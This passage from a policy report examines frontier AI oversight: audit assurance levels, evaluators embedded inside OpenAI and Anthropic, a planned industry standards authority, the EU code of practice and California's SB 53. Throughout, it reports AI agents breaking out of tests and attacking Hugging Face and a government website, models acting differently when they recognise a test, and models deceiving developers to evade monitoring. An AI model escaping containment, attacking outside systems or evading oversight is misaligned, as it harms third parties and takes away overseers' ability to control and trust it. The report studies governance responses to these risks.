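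At AAL-2, the auditor would check a sample of test logs. If the sample included the team's tests, the auditor would find that nobody was monitoring them. If it didn't, incident records or interviews might still reveal earlier warning signs, like those one OpenAI team saw in May. But an AAL-2 auditor has to assume that the sample is representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

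An AAL-3 auditor would have continuous access and could compare the full list of running tests with the list of monitored ones. This might reveal an unmonitored test in time to stop it. A company determined to cheat could still tamper with the logs or run a test it never recorded.

AAL-4 is meant to catch that kind of deception. Several independent teams would compare the work the company declared with the work its chips had run, inspect data centres at short notice, and offer rewards to employees who reported hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues took the idea partly from arms control and think governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

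The assurance level indicates how far to trust the auditor's conclusion, so a company could receive a high-assurance finding that its safeguards are terrible. Anyone who advertises an "AAL-3 audit" without publishing the conclusion hasn't told customers whether the safeguards are any good.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that AAL-1 would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Money is probably not the main obstacle to AAL-2, since $1 million is a small sum for a leading developer.

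Reading all the material may be harder. In their review of the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt later said that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). More access helps only if the auditor has enough skilled people or reliable enough tools to use it.

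### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally, and many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. Apollo stands to gain work from this, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument, since the attack happened during internal testing.

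On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in evaluators on these terms. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him and spoke of "employee-like access". By early December, both companies had arrangements with outside organisations, but on very different terms.

| Developer and assessor | Work | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors; METR needs no approval to publish |
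| Anthropic and SecureBio | Narrow reviews of biological safety | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Model testing, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards | Many details still unsettled when Anthropic announced the partnership |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people study for four months whether models try to subvert human control | OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to; Apollo will publish two reports |
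| OpenAI and METR | Assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

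Details of OpenAI's four pilots come from the assessors' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from press reports such as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, so other developers may soon follow.

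### Access and control of publication

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of these. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the six METR staff there have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that if METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

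METR is so far the only organisation in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without Anthropic's permission, while those in the bottom tier need it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Readers of a future report should therefore check which tier its writers were in, because a run of favourable reports from the bottom tier may only mean that Anthropic blocked unfavourable ones.

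OpenAI's pilots are harder to reconcile with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She added that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

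OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also set out useful procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods, but its control over interviews is a serious restriction. Under international standards, an auditor must get management's agreement to unrestricted access to the staff it needs to question before accepting an ordinary financial audit. Few investors would have much trust in a company's accounts if the company could choose which of its accountants the auditor met.

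Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, also objected that in many cases the company can approve individual members of the assessors' teams. A developer can reasonably run security checks on people who will see its most sensitive work. An independent person could review each refusal to prevent the developer from using those checks as a pretext to exclude a critic.

Apollo has better terms for publication than for access. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. The rules are stricter for conversations with OpenAI employees. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

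An engineer might tell Apollo that monitoring was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. If it has no access to those logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published rumours, but it also makes honest tips of little use in the areas where Apollo has the least access.

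Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had given credible outsiders any access, but concluded that it had not kept Altman's promise. That conclusion is fair if the pilots are the finished programme, but if they are a first step, OpenAI should be able to say when outsiders will get employee-level access.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the public and have legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic could presumably decline to continue the arrangement.

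### Who pays and accredits the auditors

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture will test this principle. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a report that discouraged customers from using Anthropic's models could hurt Accenture's main business. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

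The nonprofits' conflicts of interest are less obvious. METR introduced ideas that developers adopted, and it now assesses how they apply them. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to stress-test the company's methods for preventing deceptive behaviour, so it may now have to judge safeguards it helped to improve. Both organisations need access from developers, who can withhold it from an evaluator that embarrasses them. These conflicts are a reason to want more than one evaluator, though they don't show that either nonprofit will be lenient.

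A large experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that the method of payment matters. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the pay. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than repeating a months-long assessment of a developer. But frontier developers could easily copy the central pool by paying into a fund and letting somebody else choose the auditor.

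Brundage and colleagues would require this separation only at AAL-3 and above, where funding for the audit must come from a source other than the audited company. At lower levels they call for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

Another objection is that nobody accredits the auditors. Anyone can call themselves a frontier AI auditor, whereas an accountant needs a licence to sign a public company's accounts. State legislators have begun to deal with audit duties and registers of auditors, but there is no established test of whether an auditor can recognise a model that hides its abilities. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. They base this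 proposal on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

Some of the paper's contributors have an interest in this recommendation. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, a company that sells testing and certification. Accreditation could bring these organizations business and keep out cheaper competitors. The objection is still sound, because customers can't easily tell a skilled assessment from a superficial one. But the people who sell audits shouldn't control accreditation.

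### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

One answer is for developers to set up a body that writes the rules and certifies the auditors. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, put forward a proposal in July 2026. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Most of what is known about the plan comes from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

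The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. That plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies then decided to go ahead without the government and tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not explained how it would enforce any of this.

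The authority is best described as a plan, though some reports give the impression that it already exists. The Information reported only that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and none of them appears to have announced a launch by early December.

It is also unclear who besides the three founders would take part. Meta looks unlikely to join, since Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Zuckerberg has also argued that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

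The plan to certify auditors would fill a gap, but it would give the audited companies influence over who may audit them. Similarly, American accountants largely supervised themselves until 2002, when Congress replaced that system after accounting scandals. The authority could reduce the companies' influence by having a majority of independent directors and publishing its reasons for accepting or rejecting each auditor.

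### Brokers, nuclear plants and chemical companies

The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, the body that regulates US brokerage firms. Two other American schemes, in nuclear power and chemicals, are useful comparisons because they had less legal backing.

| Scheme | Do companies have to join? | Sanctions | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, for brokers | Yes, by federal law, for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and hears appeals |
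| INPO, for nuclear operators | Not by law, but every operator belongs | Poor grades that rival chief executives hear about, higher insurance costs, pressure on boards | A separate federal regulator can shut a plant |
| Responsible Care, for chemical companies, in the 1990s | Only if they wanted to belong to the trade association | None that members had much reason to fear | Regulators enforced pollution law but did not supervise the scheme |
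| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned | No legal duty | Not yet announced | None |

FINRA's powers depend on the law. A broker that FINRA expels generally cannot keep selling shares to the public. Firms fund FINRA and help govern it, but they cannot escape its rules by resigning. The planned authority would copy FINRA's functions without the legal duty to join or the federal supervisor, so a developer that dislikes a rule could leave and continue selling its models.

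INPO, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, shows that an industry body can have influence without FINRA's legal powers. The nuclear industry founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could destroy the whole industry. INPO inspects and grades each plant, using teams that include experienced staff from other operators. It keeps the grades confidential but discusses them at meetings of the operators' chief executives.

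INPO's influence was clearest at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years without enough effect, and it took federal regulators to shut it down in 1987, after they learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the company's leadership, and the top executives left.

Nuclear safety improved greatly in INPO's first decade. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because federal rules also became stricter and operators gained experience.

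Frontier developers have some of the same reasons to cooperate. The Hugging Face attack involved OpenAI's agents, but it increased political pressure on the whole industry. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has proposed that developers test one another's models, an arrangement that resembles INPO's use of inspectors from other plants. But most electricity companies in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they could share safety methods without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly, and a visiting tester could learn something commercially valuable. A developer may also gain if a rival has to pause.

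Responsible Care is the closest match to a voluntary body with no clear sanctions. The US chemical industry's trade association adopted it in 1988, a few years after the Bhopal disaster in India. Members promised to follow codes on topics such as pollution prevention and process safety, but in the early years the program did not require anyone outside the companies to verify that they did.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested the scheme's results using data from 1987 to 1996 on toxic emissions, which factories had to report to the US government. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. Companies with dirtier factories were more likely to join the scheme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

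King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the scheme's reputation without meeting its standards. Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison cannot prove that membership slowed their pollution cuts, but it makes it difficult to claim that the scheme sped them up.

The evidence on accidents is more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants. Sudden accidents resemble what people fear from frontier AI more than routine pollution does. They are also expensive for the company that causes them, which gives it a selfish reason to follow good advice. The authority may therefore do best where safety also protects the developer, such as in preventing agents from escaping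 tests, and probably worse where most of the harm would fall on outsiders and nobody could trace it to one company's model.

### What the authority would need

As planned, the authority looks more like Responsible Care than FINRA. A membership contract could still give it some leverage. Members could agree in advance to pay fines, let the authority publish findings against them, and give accredited auditors access for as long as they remain members, so that access would no longer depend on each company's discretion. To discourage a member from resigning during an investigation, the contract could let the authority finish and publish its report even if the member leaves.

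Because measurements of dangerous capabilities are still poor, the authority should be cautious about certifying any model as safe. It could start by standardising incident reports, which do not depend on such measurements. One company's report that agents had used an unauthorised message board in May might help another company check its own systems in June.

None of this would bind a developer that refuses to join. INPO avoided this problem by recruiting every operator, and FINRA avoids it because the law requires membership. If Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese developers don't join, the authority could make its members safer, but it could not guarantee a minimum standard for frontier AI. Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg criticised self-regulation in the days before Stan wrote about the plan.

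### Antitrust and new competitors

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. An agreement on how to report a model test would probably be easy to defend, but if the three leading developers agreed to hold back their next models until all were ready, that would look much more like competitors limiting supply. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety.

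Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, Fladgate reported. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", in which companies already at the frontier use safety rules to keep others out.

That worry has a good precedent. In the United States, many states and cities adopt the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. When the association considered approving plastic electrical conduit, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel maker that had helped organise the recruitment was not immune from antitrust claims.

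The audit fee is unlikely to be the main barrier for a new frontier developer, since an AAL-1 audit at $600,000 would add little to training costs that can exceed $100 million. The rules themselves could be a much bigger barrier. For example, if the authority required members to monitor every user, no company that lets people download its weights could comply. Brundage and colleagues designed their framework for models whose weights the developer keeps, and say that only some of it applies to open models. A body run by three companies whose best models are closed might not notice, or might not care, that its rules suit other developers badly.

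The authority could publish draft rules for comment, give votes to smaller and open-weight developers, and exempt models well below the frontier. It could also bar its members from discussing prices or release dates. A legislature or antitrust agency could then permit specific kinds of safety cooperation for a limited time, without needing to grant a general antitrust exemption.

A government supervisor would help protect the authority from antitrust claims, as well as helping with enforcement. Courts have often shielded FINRA and the stock exchanges from antitrust claims over conduct that the SEC supervises, partly because the SEC can consider competition when it reviews their rules. The three companies dropped federal oversight, which lets the authority launch sooner but probably leaves it more exposed to antitrust suits.

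## The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has government backing, unlike the standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the duties it explains come from the AI Act, which covers everyone who places general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever they are based.

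### What the AI Act requires

The Act's rules for models start with general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. Every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

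Providers of models "with systemic risk", those advanced enough to cause large-scale harm, have further duties. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in this group, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission should hear about most models well before release.

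RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces the additional duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing;
- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks from the model's development;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
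- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These duties are binding but vague. Two competent lawyers could disagree about whether a week counts as undue delay, or whether security that stops criminals but not spies is adequate. The code is meant to settle such questions.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not these duties.

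### How the experts wrote the code

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, and more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

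The list of risks that every signatory must assess became shorter during drafting. The first draft included large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, the compulsory list had four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The final text keeps those four, and signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

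The security requirement also became less specific. The third draft set RAND's third security level, or an equivalent, as the minimum. The final code requires each signatory to name the attackers it defends against, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. That is close to RAND's third level, but an assessor can no longer simply compare the company with a published scale. An appendix lists security measures, but signatories may substitute others that achieve the same aims.

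Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model providers had workshops with the experts that other participants did not get, and used this access to weaken the drafts. One reply is that the experts needed to know how developers actually test models, and that a voluntary code does little if no developer signs it. A short list of risks is also easier to test for. The complaint seems fair about discrimination, since a duty to consider a risk is much weaker than a duty to assess it every time. It is less convincing about the safety chapter as a whole, which is stricter in several places than most company frameworks.

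### The ten safety and security commitments

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The table compares that chapter's ten commitments with the frameworks that companies had already written.

| Commitment | What the signatory promises | Already in company frameworks | What the code adds |
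|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write a safety framework and review it at least yearly | The framework itself | The AI Office receives a copy, with estimates of when models will reach the next level of risk |
| 2. Identifying risks | Assess the four listed risks and look for others | Weapons and cyberattacks, in most | The same minimum list for everyone |
| 3. Analysing risks | Test the model, estimate the risk, monitor it after release | Capability tests | Outside evaluators by default; estimates of likelihood and severity |
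| 4. Accepting risks | Set measurable risk tiers and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Capability thresholds; conditions for holding a model back | A safety margin, and reasons that a regulator can examine |
| 5. Safety measures | Use safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them | Filters, refusals, staged release | Little |
| 6. Security measures | Name the likely attackers and protect the model against them | Protection of weights, in nearly all | A minimum set of attackers |
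| 7. Model reports | Explain to the AI Office why releasing the model is acceptable | Public system cards | A fuller report for the regulator, with updates |
| 8. Responsibility | Assign responsibility for risks and provide enough staff and money | Some form of accountability, in all | More detailed roles |
| 9. Serious incidents | Report them by fixed deadlines | Reporting, in Microsoft's and Anthropic's | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
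| 10. Records | Keep records for ten years and publish summaries where necessary | Published frameworks and system cards | The duty to keep records |

Outside evaluation is probably the largest addition. A signatory can skip it if the new model is demonstrably as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. The second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations can do this work.

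The fourth commitment sets no numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be. A company could still choose a lax risk tier, as it could under ISO/IEC 42001, but the AI Office can dispute that choice, which an ISO auditor cannot. Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the commitment does not expressly allow a company to loosen its requirements in response to a rival's release.

The security commitment exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download. This is sensible because anyone who might steal such a model could download a better one instead.

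The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the type of harm. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Hugging Face attack would most naturally fall under the five-day rule. The period begins only when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that has switched off its monitoring delays the deadline.

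Signatories must normally send the AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on sale, although a signatory acting in good faith can sometimes send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 working days later. The model can go on sale without the AI Office's approval, so the office may find a serious error only after millions of people have begun using it.

### What signing changes

A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. The Commission will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and must take their commitments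 into account if it sets a fine.

A company that signs the code has a recognised way to show that it complies, but it still has to make its case. Only a harmonised standard could give it a presumption of conformity, which means the Commission would have to start from the position that a company following the standard complies with the duties the standard covers. No such standard exists yet for these models.

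The Commission has also lost a way to make the code binding on everyone. The original Act let it give a code "general validity within the Union", but *Article 56* as amended in July 2026 no longer includes this power. The Commission may still write its own common rules if the AI Office finds the code inadequate.

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta was absent, as were DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other leading Chinese developers.

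Suppose OpenAI, which has signed the full code, trains a new model above the threshold. It notifies the Commission, assesses the four risks, brings in outside evaluators and sends the AI Office its report. If the AI Office later doubts the testing, OpenAI can point to the measure it followed. The AI Office could still find the testing inadequate, for instance if the evaluators had too little time or access.

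Mistral also signed all three chapters, but by July 2026 it had not published the full safety framework it promised at Seoul. It may still be complying with the code, which requires it to give a framework to the AI Office but to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, where it made the same commitments as OpenAI. For transparency and copyright, it must show compliance by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". xAI objected to the copyright provisions in particular as overreach.

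The safety chapter requires measurable tiers for all four listed risks. The frameworks of xAI and Anthropic lacked a cyber threshold, so each company would need one in the documents it gives the AI Office. xAI may also struggle to keep the promise to staff risk management properly, given the doubts about its safety team raised in the AI Safety Index.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He said that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta has the same legal duties as OpenAI, but it has to explain its own way of meeting them. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code's, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. Meta's framework leaves out loss of control and manipulation, so the Commission would probably ask about both.

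Outside evaluation is a good example of what Kaplan objected to. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not mention outside evaluators. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes that the code aims to help providers meet their duties "without creating new ones", though that doesn't prove the drafters succeeded. A better reply to Kaplan is that any guide to words like "adequate" has to be more specific than the law, and that Meta was free to refuse the code and did. Kaplan has a stronger point about how the code works in practice. If the Commission compares every company with the code, one that rejects it still has to explain each difference.

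### Enforcement since August 2026

In May 2026 the Commission still depended on developers to offer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered access to one of its cyber models, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it or have it recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

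The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also tell the provider to switch off logs that would show what the officials tested. The Commission doesn't need the company to invite it, unlike the evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

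Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than California can seek for a violation of SB 53.

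The Commission may find these powers hard to use. Before they took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office can call on a scientific panel of 60 experts, including Brundage, Wijk and Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research. But when the Commission appoints an evaluator, it must consider any contracts between that person and a provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo both have arrangements with developers, so some of the most experienced evaluators may be the hardest to appoint. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments.

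The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but the Act allows fines for failing to comply. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out external evaluations, which could gradually make one of the code's vaguer requirements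 more precise.

The safety questions concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Commission asked, among other things, whether companies ran models in environments the models could not break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission in July on their agents' attacks. They later handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

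In November the Commission asked both companies for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter to EU leaders, campaigners and researchers called for full enforcement of the Act and the code, including evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about their computing and test results. By early December the Commission did not appear to have opened formal proceedings or fined anyone under these rules.

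If it does, the companies can argue that the Act does not cover the attacks. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers told the press that this puts testing outside the Commission's authority. But Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and that phrase would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

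Whether a company can claim the exemption may depend on which models took part. The exemption would be hard to claim for a model that Europeans could already buy when its agents broke out of a test, but much easier for a prototype that the company never released. The timing may also help the companies, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

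OpenAI and Anthropic have a weaker moral case than Meta would have, because they promised when they signed the code to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the EU's courts decided that the Act does not cover testing before release, the promise would still stand, but the Commission could not fine a company for breaking it.

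## Laws that hold developers to their own published frameworks

The European Commission can tell a developer that its safeguards are inadequate, but American states have chosen a lighter approach. Their laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and penalise them for breaking it, but let them decide most of what it promises. California passed the first such law, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, and Australia is planning a stricter one after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website.

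### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duty applies to large frontier developers, which must write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. Under the text in AGORA's archive, the framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices";
- setting thresholds for catastrophic risk and assessing models against them;
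- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the results and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that staff carry out these processes;
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets round oversight.

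The law requires a company to describe its approach to each matter but rarely prescribes the approach. For example, a company could write that it brings in third parties when its managers think this would be useful.

SB 53's item on standards likewise does not name any standard or require a company to adopt one. A developer could currently cite ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk management framework, neither of which limits how dangerous a model may be. The requirement could become more useful if a standards body published a good test for hacking ability, because a developer that ignored the test would then have an obvious gap in its framework. The law does not say who decides when a practice has become an industry consensus, so a company could argue that a practice followed by only three of its four main rivals does not qualify.

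A large developer must also publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

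Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Stolen or altered weights and loss of control count only if somebody dies or is hurt. Harm from a catastrophe also counts. The only other qualifying incident is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in this way.

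SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Smaller frontier developers have some of these duties, but the penalties apply only to large ones.

### When a promised safeguard is missing

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue writes in its framework that it will not release a model with strong hacking ability until it has a filter that blocks requests for attack code. It releases such a model in March, but the filter isn't ready until April. Nobody uses the model for an attack in the meantime.

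Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53. Customers, rivals and campaign groups can complain to the attorney general but cannot bring their own cases under the law, and the Office of Emergency Services cannot impose fines. The best evidence of a violation would probably come from an employee. SB 53 protects employees who report violations only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law protects employees more widely.

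The attorney general would have to show that each of these was more likely than not:

- The company and the model met the law's thresholds for revenue and computing.
- The framework in force in March required the filter for this model.
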